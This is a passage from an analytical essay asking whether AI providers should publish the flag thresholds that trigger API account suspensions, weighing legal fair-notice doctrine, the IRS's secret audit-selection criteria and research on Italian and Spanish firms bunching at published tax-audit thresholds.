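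Both points favour API customers. Losing access to a model can put a small firm out of business, and a threshold is an enforcement decision that shapes what a broad usage policy means in practice. But no other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion, and the usual rule is less favourable to businesses.

### What a regulator owes a business

That rule comes from *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). A village near Chicago required shops to get a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and a shop that sold records and smoking accessories challenged the wording. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, explaining that economic regulation gets a less strict test because its subject is often narrower, and because businesses can be expected to read the relevant law before acting and may be able to ask the authorities what an unclear rule means.

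Most API customers are businesses, but the reasons for the looser test, which might favour providers, only partly apply to them. A customer can read the usage policy before it builds a product and may be able to ask whether a planned use is allowed, but it can't look up the suspension threshold. Usage policies also aren't narrow, since a single one can cover weapons, harassment, fraud and much else.

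Regulators also have to give businesses fair notice before they penalise them. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed a $25,000 fine that the US Environmental Protection Agency had imposed on General Electric for distilling contaminated solvent so that it could reuse some of it. The agency believed that its regulations did not allow this step. The judges accepted that interpretation as permissible but threw out the fine. They held that an agency's regulations and other public statements must allow a company acting in good faith to identify with "ascertainable certainty" what the agency expects. General Electric could not have done so, and different parts of the agency had disagreed about the rule.

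API customers cannot work out a provider's suspension threshold from its public statements. Knowing only the usage policy is not enough for firms that cannot avoid being flagged.

*FCC v. Fox* (2012) concerned a regulator that changed how much it would tolerate. In 2001 the Federal Communications Commission, which polices indecency on American television, issued guidance that considered whether a broadcast dwelt on or repeated offensive material. In 2004 it announced that a single fleeting expletive could break the rules. It then applied this stricter standard to programmes that had already aired, including two awards shows on Fox and an episode of *NYPD Blue* with a few seconds of nudity, for which ABC and its affiliated stations faced fines of about $1.24 million. The Supreme Court unanimously set aside the commission's decisions because the broadcasters did not have fair notice of the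 change.

The commission's tolerance for brief lapses was part of its definition of indecency, so it resembles the score at which a classifier flags a request more than the number of flags that leads to a suspension. Still, the case suggests one reason providers might hesitate to publish either figure. The commission got into difficulty because it had told broadcasters what to expect and then changed its policy. By analogy, a provider that published its threshold would owe customers a warning before lowering it, and OpenAI says it is still calibrating some of its safeguards. Giving that warning would be reasonable, but it could slow the provider's response to a new kind of abuse.

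### Where the doctrine stops

All these cases concerned what a law prohibits or which penalties it allows. The doctrine is much less relevant to how officials choose among people who have broken a clear law.

In *United States v. Batchelder* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that two overlapping provisions of a federal statute gave a defendant all the notice the Constitution required, even though their penalties differed. Milton Batchelder, a felon who had received a firearm, had broken both provisions. One carried up to five years in prison and the other up to two, and the prosecutor chose the first. The Court reasoned that both provisions made clear what they prohibited and what the possible penalties were. Batchelder could not know which one a prosecutor would use, but he would have been no better off under a single law with a choice of punishments. The Court added that the prosecutor's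 discretion was not "unfettered", since the Constitution still limits selective enforcement.

A provider could rely heavily on this case. If its policy clearly forbids instructions for making nerve agents and says violations may lead to suspension, customers know the rule and the possible penalty. They are no more entitled to know how many violations the provider will overlook than Batchelder was to know which charge he would face.

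The Court went further in *Beckles v. United States* (2017), holding that nobody could challenge the federal sentencing guidelines for vagueness because they were only advisory. Travis Beckles had received a 30-year sentence for possessing a sawed-off shotgun as a felon. The judge had consulted guidelines that contained the same wording the Court had struck down in Johnson's case. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that judges had once chosen sentences with almost no guidance, which was constitutional, so vague guidance could hardly be unconstitutional. Even if the guidelines had been clear, Beckles could not have known what sentence to expect, because the judge could depart from them.

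If a provider announced a threshold of 500 flags a month but kept the right to suspend anyone at any time, a customer with 100 flags could still be suspended. For the number to be of much use as notice, the provider would also have to promise not to suspend customers below it, except perhaps for the most serious violations.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Beckles should lose, because official commentary on the guidelines mentioned sawed-off shotguns. But she thought it unsound to exempt all the guidelines from the doctrine against vague laws. In more than 80% of cases, judges imposed a sentence within the recommended range or went below it at the government's request. She argued that guidelines with this much influence should have to meet the same standard of clarity as the laws they help to apply.

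Thomas and Sotomayor's disagreement suggests asking how far a suspension threshold determines the outcome. At Microsoft, a pattern of flags leads to a review, and the reviewers can decide that the customer did nothing wrong. If reviewers often clear customers, the threshold is advisory in the way that Thomas described. If they nearly always confirm what the system recommends, the threshold in practice decides whether a business keeps its account, and Sotomayor's argument applies. A threshold that triggered automatic suspension would not be advisory at all. Microsoft does not publish how often its reviewers disagree with the system, so customers can't tell how much the threshold matters.

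### Rules for the public and rules for officials

The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen argued that there can be good reasons for officials to follow rules the public does not know about. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), he distinguished conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials how to treat people who may have misbehaved. He imagined a society in which the public lives in one soundproof room and officials in another, so lawmakers can send a different message to each.

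One of his examples was duress, the defence that excuses people who commit a crime under threat. It seems harsh to punish someone for giving in to a threat that few could resist, but if everyone knew about the excuse, some people might give in too easily. In the imaginary society, lawmakers could tell the public only that the crime is forbidden, and tell judges to excuse those who acted under duress. In real societies, the public can find out what judges are told, but Dan-Cohen thought the law sometimes achieves a partial separation because most people know little about its details.

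A suspension threshold is a decision rule in this sense. The provider tells customers not to allow bomb-making instructions and tells its staff to suspend an account after 500 flags. If customers knew the number, some might treat it as an allowance.

An obvious objection is that this arrangement deceives people. The public in the soundproof room believes the law is stricter than it is, and judges enforce different rules from the ones lawmakers announced. Dan-Cohen recognised that this is in tension with the rule of law, but he did not think this made every separation of the two kinds of rule illegitimate.

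AI providers can avoid much of the deception without publishing a figure. Anthropic tells customers that it applies "ongoing thresholds" to violations across an account, so they know that thresholds exist but not what they are. Withholding the figures isn't lying, but a provider would deceive its customers if it claimed to suspend every account that broke a rule while tolerating hundreds of violations.

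False positives are a bigger problem for this defence of secrecy. A person who obeys the law never needs the duress defence, and a person who breaks the law under threat is treated more leniently than they expected. A threshold is similarly lenient towards a customer whose flags are all correct. But the firm with 200 false flags a day could follow every conduct rule and still lose its account under a decision rule it had never seen. Dan-Cohen's example doesn't support keeping rules secret when they can hurt people who have done nothing wrong.

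Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, viewed hidden enforcement policies much less favourably. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), he argued that officials need discretion but usually have too much of it. He wanted them to confine it by setting limits, structure it by publishing their policies, reasons and precedents, and check it by having others review their decisions. In *Police Discretion* (1975), he found that Chicago police enforced many laws selectively while pretending to enforce them all, and he urged police departments to make their real policies public.

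A secret threshold does only part of what Davis recommended. It confines the discretion of a provider's staff, and an appeal process may check that discretion, but customers still can't compare their treatment with a stated policy. However, Davis argued mainly for fairness between cases, and a provider could achieve much of that by publishing the factors it considers and its reasons in past cases. He was also writing about public officials, who have no competitors and answer to voters.

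### A broad clause with a hidden number

Suppose a provider's usage policy forbids "content that could facilitate harm", and the provider suspends any account that receives more than 1,500 flags in a month but keeps this threshold secret. A chemistry question about explosive mixtures might or might not fall under the clause. On its own, the clause would let staff suspend almost any customer, much as the Jacksonville ordinance let police arrest almost anyone. Does the threshold solve this problem?

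Courts do allow officials to save a vague law by interpreting it more precisely. In Grayned's case, the Supreme Court relied on earlier rulings in which Illinois judges had read similar wording narrowly. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, criticises this practice as contradictory, and adds that laws which aren't vague can also fail to give people notice. But even a court that accepted the practice would look for an interpretation of what the clause prohibits, and the figure of 1,500 only specifies how many flags are too many, not what deserves a flag.

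This matters because the provider can change what it flags without changing the threshold. Say the threshold is 1,500 flags a month and the tutoring firm gets 1,000. The provider then trains a new version of the classifier that applies "facilitate harm" more broadly and flags twice as many requests. The firm now gets 2,000 flags and loses its account, although its pupils are asking the same questions as before and neither the clause nor the threshold has changed. If the provider had published the threshold, the figure would have been accurate throughout, and the firm would have felt safe until it was suspended.

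The threshold limits arbitrary enforcement somewhat, because staff who follow it can't suspend a firm over one awkward question. But it can also make an arbitrary decision look objective. In *Papachristou*, the Supreme Court worried that police would use vagrancy charges to cover "real but undisclosed grounds" for an arrest. Any large customer accumulates flags under a clause this broad, so a provider that wanted to drop a customer for commercial reasons could cite its flag total. Anthropic's notice to Belo, which cited "a high volume of signals", gave the company no way to rule out such a pretext, although there is no evidence that Anthropic used one.

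The hidden threshold matters much less when the clause is narrow, such as a ban on instructions for making explosives. The firm knows what to screen for, and if the classifier flags something else, the firm can cite the clause to dispute the flag. Under the broad clause, it could not show that a flag was a mistake. A customer that wants to know its risk of suspension would therefore do better to ask first for a narrower clause, with examples of what the provider flags, and then for the threshold.

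## Why do tax authorities keep their audit criteria secret?

Much like AI providers, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes its rules and the penalties for breaking them, but doesn't disclose how it chooses which tax returns to audit. Congress wrote this secrecy into law in 1981, so AI providers can cite it as a long-standing precedent. Government auditors and academics have since examined some of the confidential criteria, and their reports help show what the secrecy protects and what it can conceal.

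### How the IRS scores a return

The IRS can audit only a small share of returns, so it looks for the ones most likely to contain large errors. In 1960 its staff still selected them by hand. The agency later began scoring each return with a statistical formula called the discriminant function, or DIF. While working for the agency in the 1980s, Hiniker described the method in *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*.

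The IRS first audited a random sample of returns in depth, then compared the returns on which the audit had raised the tax substantially with those on which it had changed little or nothing. In Hiniker's hypothetical example, 20% of the returns with large errors reported between $201 and $225 on a certain line, but only 8% of the accurate ones did. An amount in that range is therefore 2.5 times as common among the returns with large errors. The formula multiplies this ratio by a weight to allow for overlap between lines of the return. With a weight of 2, the line adds 5 points to the score. An amount between $226 and $250, which is equally common in both groups, adds only 2.

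The full score is the sum of these points:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is the ratio for the amount reported on a line, and w is that line's weight. The IRS generally found that it needed only 10 to 15 lines. It grouped taxpayers into classes by income and by whether they had a farm or another business, and built a separate formula for each class.

A high score can lead to a review by staff, who decide whether to audit. *IRS Return Selection* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives figures for this process. In fiscal year 2013, 1,552,714 individual returns scored above the threshold that marked them as potentially the most inaccurate. Staff reviewed 151,836 of them and selected 77,446 for audit, so a return above the threshold had about a one in 20 chance of an audit. The IRS reviews more returns than it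 needs so that auditors always have cases ready. A return that was not audited had therefore not necessarily satisfied a reviewer.

### How the secrecy became law

In the 1970s Philip and Susan Long, a Washington State couple whom the IRS had audited, began requesting the agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Their requests included data from its random audits, without the taxpayers' names. In *Long v. IRS* (1979), a federal appeals court held that the law protecting taxpayers' privacy did not cover data that could not be used to identify anyone, and sent the case back to the trial court.

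The government feared that a statistician could use such data to reconstruct the DIF formula, so in 1981 Congress amended section 6103(b)(2) of the tax code. Under the amendment, no law requires the IRS to disclose its standards for selecting returns to audit, or the data behind them, "if the Secretary determines that such disclosure will seriously impair" tax enforcement. The Secretary heads the Treasury, the department that includes the IRS.

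The law makes secrecy depend on a judgment about harm, but the agency's lawyers seem to treat DIF scores as confidential by default. The IRS's *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019) is a short email from one of them about what the agency had to hand over in a lawsuit. The lawyer wrote that the IRS would withhold a DIF score under section 6103 and needed no other legal privilege to do so. The email quotes the amendment but stops before the condition about serious impairment.

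Someone who collected enough tax returns together with their audit scores could work out roughly how many points each line contributed, though a single score would reveal little. An AI provider faces a similar problem if it tells customers which requests it flagged, because someone misusing the service through many accounts could use that information to work out what the classifier flags.

The Freedom of Information Act also has a broader exception, exemption 7(E), for law enforcement techniques and for guidelines whose release "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". In *Lowenstein v. Department of Homeland Security* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York used tax examples to distinguish guidelines from techniques. An instruction to prosecute only people who evade more than $100,000 would be a guideline, while advice to audit cash businesses more closely because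 they are more likely to cheat would be a technique. The court held that an agency has to show a risk of circumvention only when it withholds a guideline.

By this reasoning, a suspension threshold is a guideline and detection signals are techniques, so a government agency would have to justify hiding the threshold but not the signals. That justification may not be hard to give. In *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the IRS withhold guidelines for settling tax shelter cases, and required only a logical explanation of how their release might create a risk. The Act applies only to federal agencies, so AI companies can keep both thresholds and signals secret without explaining why.

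### How strong are the reasons for secrecy?

The main official reason is that taxpayers might game the criteria, and it is persuasive for the DIF formula. In Hiniker's example, a taxpayer who reported $226 instead of $225 would lower their score by 3 points. Few people would work this out themselves, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 95% of American taxpayers use a professional preparer or guided software. A program with the formula could find the cheapest way for each customer to stay under the threshold.

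Gaming would also make the formula less accurate, because the IRS fitted it to returns from people who did not know how it worked. If taxpayers learned to avoid suspicious amounts, dishonest returns would look more like honest ones, and the IRS would have to audit another random sample to find new warning signs. In Hiniker's time it carried out these audits every three years.

Some figures on a tax return are hard to falsify. The IRS compares wages and interest with reports from employers and banks, so a false figure would create a mismatch. Business income is often harder to check. GAO estimated that individuals' underreporting of business income and the related self-employment tax accounted for $179 billion a year, nearly 40% of the gap between the tax Americans owed and what they paid voluntarily and on time.

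The IRS also uses a secret dollar threshold for some of the simpler audits it conducts by post. Officials described it as the point at which an audit recovers enough tax to justify its cost. GAO knew the figure but left it out of its report because publishing it "could impair IRS's efforts to enforce the tax laws". This threshold is more like a provider's limit on flags than the DIF formula is, since a dishonest person who knew it would know how much they could get away with. The concern is reasonable, because businesses in Italy and Spain have adjusted their reported figures to stay on the favourable side of published thresholds.

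Still, secrecy made the threshold easy to neglect. It had been in place for at least four years and possibly ten, and the IRS had never evaluated whether it should change. Taxpayers and their advisers could not argue that the figure was too high or too low because they did not know it.

The case for keeping an audit formula secret mainly supports keeping an AI provider's detection signals secret, because misusers who knew them could disguise their requests. It gives less support to a secret suspension threshold. If misusers exploited a published limit of 500 flags a month, the provider could lower it, whereas a tax authority would have to run thousands of audits to replace its formula.

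### What researchers found in the audit data

The IRS does not ask taxpayers about their race or use race to select returns for audit. But Elzayn and colleagues found that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They studied about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000.

The researchers estimated how likely each taxpayer was to be Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. One method counted a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, which tends to understate the gap. The other fitted a straight line to audit rates plotted against that probability, which tends to overstate it. The true gap should therefore lie between the two results, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points.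 The researchers tested this reasoning on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include race.

The gap was largest among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for low- and middle-income workers that can exceed the tax they owe. Differences in audit rates between Black and other EITC claimants accounted for 70% to 73% of the overall gap. Another 20% or so arose because Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other taxpayers.

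The IRS selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns it audited through a system called the Dependent Database, and not through DIF. This system checks mainly whether taxpayers qualify for credits, for example by comparing the children they claim with birth and custody records. It selects returns without human review. To see why it chose so many Black taxpayers, the researchers took EITC returns from the IRS's random audits, on which they knew the true errors, and simulated other ways of choosing among them:

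| Basis for choosing which EITC claimants to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment of tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment of tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when audits target all unpaid tax instead of overclaimed credits. The claimants with the largest underpayments were disproportionately not Black, and most had hidden business income. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, which led to large overclaims of credits.

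The choice of target explains only part of the gap. If the IRS could have identified the largest overclaims perfectly, the gap would have been 1.08 percentage points instead of 1.96. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that prediction errors account for some of the difference. For example, birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father.

The IRS had a practical reason to concentrate on credits. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The researchers estimated that changing the target would uncover enough unpaid tax to more than cover the extra cost, but the IRS might have to conduct fewer audits at first.

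Secrecy only partly hid the racial disparity in audits. Government documents already said that the Dependent Database looked for invalid claims to credits, and in 2019 researchers pointed out that the most heavily audited counties had mostly Black populations. But to confirm the pattern, researchers needed confidential data and co-authors at the IRS and the Treasury, which reviewed the results to prevent disclosure of the audit process. Publishing the selection rules might not have revealed the disparity, because the rules do not mention race and the public would still have needed to know whom the IRS was auditing.

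Figures on whom an AI provider flags and suspends could likewise reveal that its classifier wrongly flags security researchers or speakers of a certain dialect more often than other people. A published threshold of 500 flags a month would not reveal this.

The IRS responded fairly quickly after the research became public. In May 2023 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers disproportionately. That September the IRS (2023) said its work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised substantially fewer postal audits of the EITC and similar credits, and said it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It also began testing two other ways of selecting EITC returns and promised to publish the results. Werfel later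 said the IRS had dramatically reduced these audits, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*.

### Confidential oversight instead of publicity

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) can examine audit criteria that the public cannot see, which is a possible compromise between secrecy and disclosure. Its 2015 review of the IRS division that audits small businesses and self-employed people found some useful safeguards, such as a rule that staff who review a return cannot later audit it.

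But the division promised "fairness" without defining it. Some staff thought it was fair to ignore where a taxpayer lived, while others wanted to consider location because living costs vary. Records were also incomplete. Nine of 30 files on returns that the IRS had chosen and then dropped had no record of the decision or the reason for it. The IRS accepted GAO's seven recommendations and later adopted a definition of fairness.

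The next review, GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), found more serious problems in the Dependent Database. Some risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. Under certain conditions, a return could also score lower than another even though it triggered all the same warnings and more. For instance, if a model averaged the scores of its warnings, a return with one warning of 90 would score 90, but a second warning of 50 would lower that to 70. If the IRS had published the model, outsiders might have spotted this flaw much sooner, but dishonest taxpayers might also have exploited it. The IRS had used the model since 2009 and replaced it in 2024.

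GAO also criticised how the IRS measured success. The IRS wanted few audits to end without a change to the return, because that suggested it was choosing the right people. But it also counted an audit as a success if the taxpayer failed to reply and lost the credit by default. Between 25% and 36% of Dependent Database audits in fiscal years 2017 to 2022 ended because the taxpayer did not respond. IRS officials said past research did not suggest that many of these people qualified for the EITC, but acknowledged that some probably did. Anthropic's appeal figures have a similar gap, since they leave out wrongly banned users who never appealed.

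The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations in 2024. GAO's work shows that confidential oversight can find faults without revealing the criteria. But it can take many years, and the agency still has to act on the findings. AI providers' suspension systems have no equivalent of GAO, although outside auditors could do part of its work.

The IRS publishes its audit procedures but hides its selection criteria. *Campus Exam Return Selection, Delivery and Monitoring* (2025), a section of the IRS staff manual that covers postal audits, lists factors that staff should consider, including the burden on taxpayers and the reliability of data. The IRS has blacked out long passages, including much of the part on the Dependent Database. The manual requires a director to certify each year that selection for the refundable credit programmes is impartial, but the same director is responsible for the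 criteria.

The IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its head wants an "AI-first IRS", according to Heckman (2026) in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*. The agency has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to Cohn (2026) in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*. One pilot gives an AI agent a role in the later stages of potential fraud cases, though a person still makes the decision, according to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026). As the IRS relies more on AI, outside checks become more important, because confidential criteria could now affect many taxpayers with fewer staff to notice mistakes.

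### How an audit differs from a suspension

The tax precedent gives only limited support for secret suspension thresholds, because a suspension is a penalty, while an audit is only an inquiry. A taxpayer audited by mistake can produce records showing that the return was correct. If the IRS disagrees, the taxpayer can appeal to an independent office within the agency, and most taxpayers can ask the U.S. Tax Court to review any extra tax before they have to pay it. A suspended API customer loses access before it can appeal, and its product may not work in the meantime.

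Tax law is also public and detailed. People may find it confusing, but they can look up the rules, and an honest taxpayer can work out what they owe without knowing the DIF threshold. A usage policy can be much broader, and the threshold matters far more to a customer like the one with 200 false flags a day.

The difference is smaller for people who claim refundable credits. GAO reported that the IRS conducts most postal audits of these claims before it pays the refund, and freezes the credit until the audit ends. For 2014, the EITC alone was worth up to $6,143 to a family with three or more children. A family that needs this money for rent suffers as soon as the IRS selects its return, even if it later proves it was entitled to the credit. These audits are the closest tax equivalent to a suspension, and researchers found the largest racial gap among them.

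AI providers have a stronger reason than tax authorities to act quickly. The IRS can select a return for audit up to three years after a taxpayer files it and still recover unpaid tax with interest and penalties. A provider cannot take back instructions for making a nerve agent once a misuser has them. This is a good reason to suspend some accounts before hearing from the customer, but it applies only to a small class of severe violations, not to every account that accumulates flags.

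## What happened when tax authorities published an audit threshold?

For two decades, Italy gave each small business a revenue figure and promised not to audit the business on certain grounds if it declared at least that much. The US Internal Revenue Service refuses to do this. Italian firms clustered at the threshold, many of them probably to hide the rest of their income. Even so, the most thorough study of the scheme suggests that they declared more on average than they would have under a secret rule. In Spain, firms faced closer monitoring above a known level of revenue, and they declared less.

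### How the Sector Studies worked

Italy introduced the Sector Studies (*Studi di Settore*) in 1998 for self-employed people and for firms with revenue of up to about €5.2 million. The tax authority used a separate formula for each sector to predict a firm's revenue from its reported costs, staff, equipment, premises and location. A firm entered these details into a free program called Gerico, saw its predicted revenue, and could then change the figure it planned to declare. If it declared at least the predicted amount, the authority could not use the Sector Studies as grounds for auditing its revenue, but could still audit it for other reasons.

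The authority released the program between February and May, after the tax year had ended. By then a firm could still change how much it reported but not how much it sold, which makes the scheme unusually useful for studying evasion.

In *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024) analysed more than 26 million of these filings for 2007 to 2016. They began with a model of how a firm decides what to declare.

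### A firm's choice at the threshold

In the model, a firm that hides some of its revenue saves tax, but risks a penalty and has to go to some trouble, such as keeping a second set of accounts. Its expected gain from hiding an amount e is:

gain = t × e × (1 − p × g) − c(e)

Here t is the tax rate and p is the chance of an audit, which is high if the firm declares less than its threshold and low otherwise. If an audit finds the hidden revenue, the firm pays g times the tax it evaded. The last term, c(e), is the cost of concealment, which rises faster and faster as the firm hides more.

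Suppose, for illustration, that all revenue is taxable, the threshold is €100,000, the tax rate is 25%, and a firm that is caught pays double the tax it evaded. The chance of an audit is 14% below the threshold and 5% at or above it. Hiding €10,000 costs the firm €450 in trouble, and hiding €20,000 costs €1,800. The firm does best to hide €20,000 if its audit risk is 14% and €25,000 if its risk is 5%.

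A firm with a true revenue of €110,000 has a close decision to make. It can declare €90,000 and accept the higher risk, or declare €100,000 and hide only half as much at the lower risk. Both options give it an expected gain of €1,800. Firms with slightly more revenue prefer to declare exactly €100,000. The model therefore divides firms into four groups:

- those with less than €20,000 of true revenue declare nothing;
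- those with between €20,000 and €110,000 hide €20,000 and accept the higher risk;
- those with between €110,000 and €125,000 declare exactly €100,000;
- those with more than €125,000 hide €25,000 and enjoy the lower risk.

Suppose instead that the authority keeps its rule secret and every firm expects a 9.5% chance of an audit, halfway between the two. Each firm then hides €22,500 if it has that much.

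| True revenue | Declared under the secret rule | Declared under the published threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000 | €0 | €0 | None |
| €80,000 | €57,500 | €60,000 | +€2,500 |
| €112,000 | €89,500 | €100,000 | +€10,500 |
| €140,000 | €117,500 | €115,000 | −€2,500 |

With one firm of each kind, publication raises total declared revenue by €10,500. With six firms of the last kind and one of each other kind, it lowers the total by €2,000. So theory alone can't settle whether a tax authority should publish its threshold. The answer depends on how many firms are close enough below the threshold to raise their declared revenue to it, and how many are already above it and can declare less.

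### What the filings show

Many Italian firms declared almost exactly the revenue Gerico predicted. Economists call this bunching, an unusual concentration of people or firms just on the favourable side of a known threshold. Di Gregorio and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of declared revenue to estimate how many filings would normally fall within one percentage point above the threshold. In 2007 to 2010, the number of filings in excess of that estimate was 9.56 times the estimate itself.

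Several correlations suggest that much of the bunching came from evasion, although an honest firm could land on its threshold by chance. Bunching was greater in provinces where other measures suggested more cheating, including unpaid television licences, unregistered buildings spotted in aerial photographs, and 620,000 anonymous reports posted on a website. It was also greater in sectors that sell to consumers, who have little reason to keep receipts, and among sole traders, who have simpler accounts than companies.

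The threshold also affected honest firms. A shop that truly earned €80,000 when Gerico predicted €100,000 faced a higher audit risk although it had hidden nothing, much like an API customer that collects false flags. It could avoid this risk only by paying tax on money it had not earned. The researchers assume in their model that no firm does this, and they cite earlier work that found such over-reporting to be rare in Italy.

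### The reform of 2011

From 2011 the government gave firms more reason to meet the threshold. Under what it called the reward regime, firms that declared at least their predicted revenue and whose accounts passed some plausibility checks were protected from more kinds of audit. The tax authority also had one year less to audit them. The government promised closer scrutiny of all other firms.

The reform reached 54 sectors in the first year and 155 by 2015, so Di Gregorio and colleagues could compare sectors that had joined with those that had not yet. Firms moved towards the threshold from both sides, as the model predicts. Firms that had been below it declared more relative to their predicted revenue, especially if they were close to it, while firms that had been above it declared less.

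The increases outweighed the reductions, and mean reported profits in the reformed sectors were on average 16.2% higher over six years than they would otherwise have been. Firms also reported higher costs, but these offset only part of the extra revenue they reported. An earlier version of the study, *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022), suggests one reason why the costs did not offset all of it. Gerico used a firm's costs to predict its revenue, so a firm that inflated its costs also raised its own threshold.

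The 16.2% figure is probably less reliable than it looks. It comes from firms that filed every year for a decade, which were larger than other firms and more likely to meet the conditions for protection. It also depends on the assumption that, without the reform, sectors that joined early would have grown at the same pace as those that joined later. By the fifth year after the first sectors joined, every sector in the sample had joined, so the later estimates have no direct comparison group. The researchers found a similar pattern using a method that avoids some of these problems, but it could cover only the first four years.

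### Was the published threshold better than a secret one?

Italy had published its thresholds since 1998. The 2011 reform changed how much a firm gained by reaching them, so it did not test disclosure against secrecy. Di Gregorio and colleagues inferred their conclusion about secrecy from their model.

They reasoned that a small gap between the two audit risks is enough to bring many firms up to the threshold, and that each further widening brings fewer. So if widening an already large gap still raised declarations, the original gap must have raised them too, compared with no gap. They used a rule with no gap to represent secrecy, because a firm that doesn't know the threshold can't tell which side of it is safer.

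The theorem behind this argument assumes that the authority audits few firms, that the reform's cut in audit risk above the threshold was large enough relative to any increase below it, and that true incomes follow a suitable distribution. The researchers consider these conditions plausible for small Italian businesses, but nobody can observe true incomes directly.

The comparison may also make disclosure look better than it is, because the model counts only what firms declare and leaves out the tax that audits recover. The researchers justify this on the grounds that audits of small firms bring in little money. But a secret formula like the one the IRS uses is valuable largely because it helps auditors find the worst cases. An AI provider has even less reason to ignore what its enforcement catches, since it suspends accounts to stop misuse.

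Di Gregorio and Paradisi had earlier tried to measure the benefit of disclosure more directly by fitting a model to the bunching in 2007 to 2010. They estimated that firms declared 6.3% to 7.7% more revenue than they would have without knowing their thresholds. This estimate also relied on a model of how firms would behave under secret thresholds, behavior that nobody had observed, and the 2024 paper no longer includes it.

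### Other research on Italy

Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer Behavior When Audit Rules Are Known*, studied about 23,000 filings from manufacturers for 2005. They found that firms tended to report less when they knew an audit had become less likely, which fits the behaviour of firms above the threshold in the later study. Larger firms reported more relative to their predicted revenue. Several other factors that should matter in theory, including tax rates and penalties, had no clear effect. Santoro and Fiorio called their results descriptive because they had no comparable firms outside the scheme.

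Firms could also influence their own thresholds. A manufacturer that understated its materials or staff would get a lower threshold, and the authority rarely checked these figures, at least until 2006. But a firm that understates its costs usually pays tax on a higher profit, which makes the threshold harder to abuse than if lowering it were free.

They observe that Italy did not publish how often it audited firms that declared less than their predicted revenue. The chance was only about 4%, but by anecdotal accounts, tax consultants had spread the idea that an audit was automatic. Firms knew the threshold but probably overestimated the risk of falling below it. Some of the scheme's success may have depended on this mistake, in which case publishing the audit rate as well would have made the scheme less effective.

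Evidence from another Italian reform suggests that firms respond to the audit risk they perceive. Until 2005, small businesses that adopted stricter accounting standards had an especially low chance of an audit. The government ended this arrangement in 2006. Santoro (2017), in *Do small businesses respond to a change in tax audit rules?*, found that reported profits and turnover then rose among the businesses most likely to think their risk had increased. A promise not to audit people can therefore reduce the income they report, even if the authority makes it in return for good behaviour.

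*A strategic analysis of the Italian audit mechanism*, a theoretical paper, argues that the Sector Studies made it easier for evaders to coordinate. People are more willing to cheat when others do, and the Sector Studies, together with the government's habit of changing policy at its discretion, could help a whole profession settle on under-reporting. Di Gregorio and colleagues' results don't rule this out. They show that a stronger incentive at the threshold raised declarations, but firms that declared exactly the predicted amount may still have under-reported substantially.

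### Spain's line at €6 million

In 1995 Spain set up a special unit to monitor firms with annual revenue above about €6 million. Firms on either side of the threshold paid the same tax rates and filed the same forms, but the unit had more auditors per firm, and its auditors were, on average, better qualified. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) examined the accounts of 285,570 firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007.

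Firms' reported revenues clearly bunched just below the threshold. Firms in the affected range reduced their reported revenue by about €94,000 on average, or 1.6%. This average includes many firms that did not react. Those that did cut their reported revenue by somewhere between €276,000 and €520,000.

A firm can stay below the €6 million threshold by selling less or by hiding sales. Firms just below it reported unusually high spending on materials and unusually low wages. If they had only sold less, they should have looked like efficient businesses, with low spending on both materials and labour for each euro of sales. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez concluded that firms were also misreporting their figures, since overstated purchases and unreported wages both reduce tax. Anecdotal evidence suggests that some owners split their business into several companies to keep each one under the threshold.

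The response was stronger in sectors such as heavy manufacturing and wholesale, whose customers are other firms that keep invoices. An extra auditor is more likely to catch an evader when there are invoices to check. The later journal version of the study (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) reports the same pattern. The researchers found no bunching at another revenue limit, below which firms qualified for a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, so Spanish firms seem to have cared more about who would examine their accounts than about the official tax rate.

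Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimated that Spain would gain by extending closer monitoring to smaller firms. They did not recommend hiding the threshold. The problem was weaker enforcement below it, which gave firms that knew the threshold a reason to stay under it.

### Announced audit rates in the laboratory

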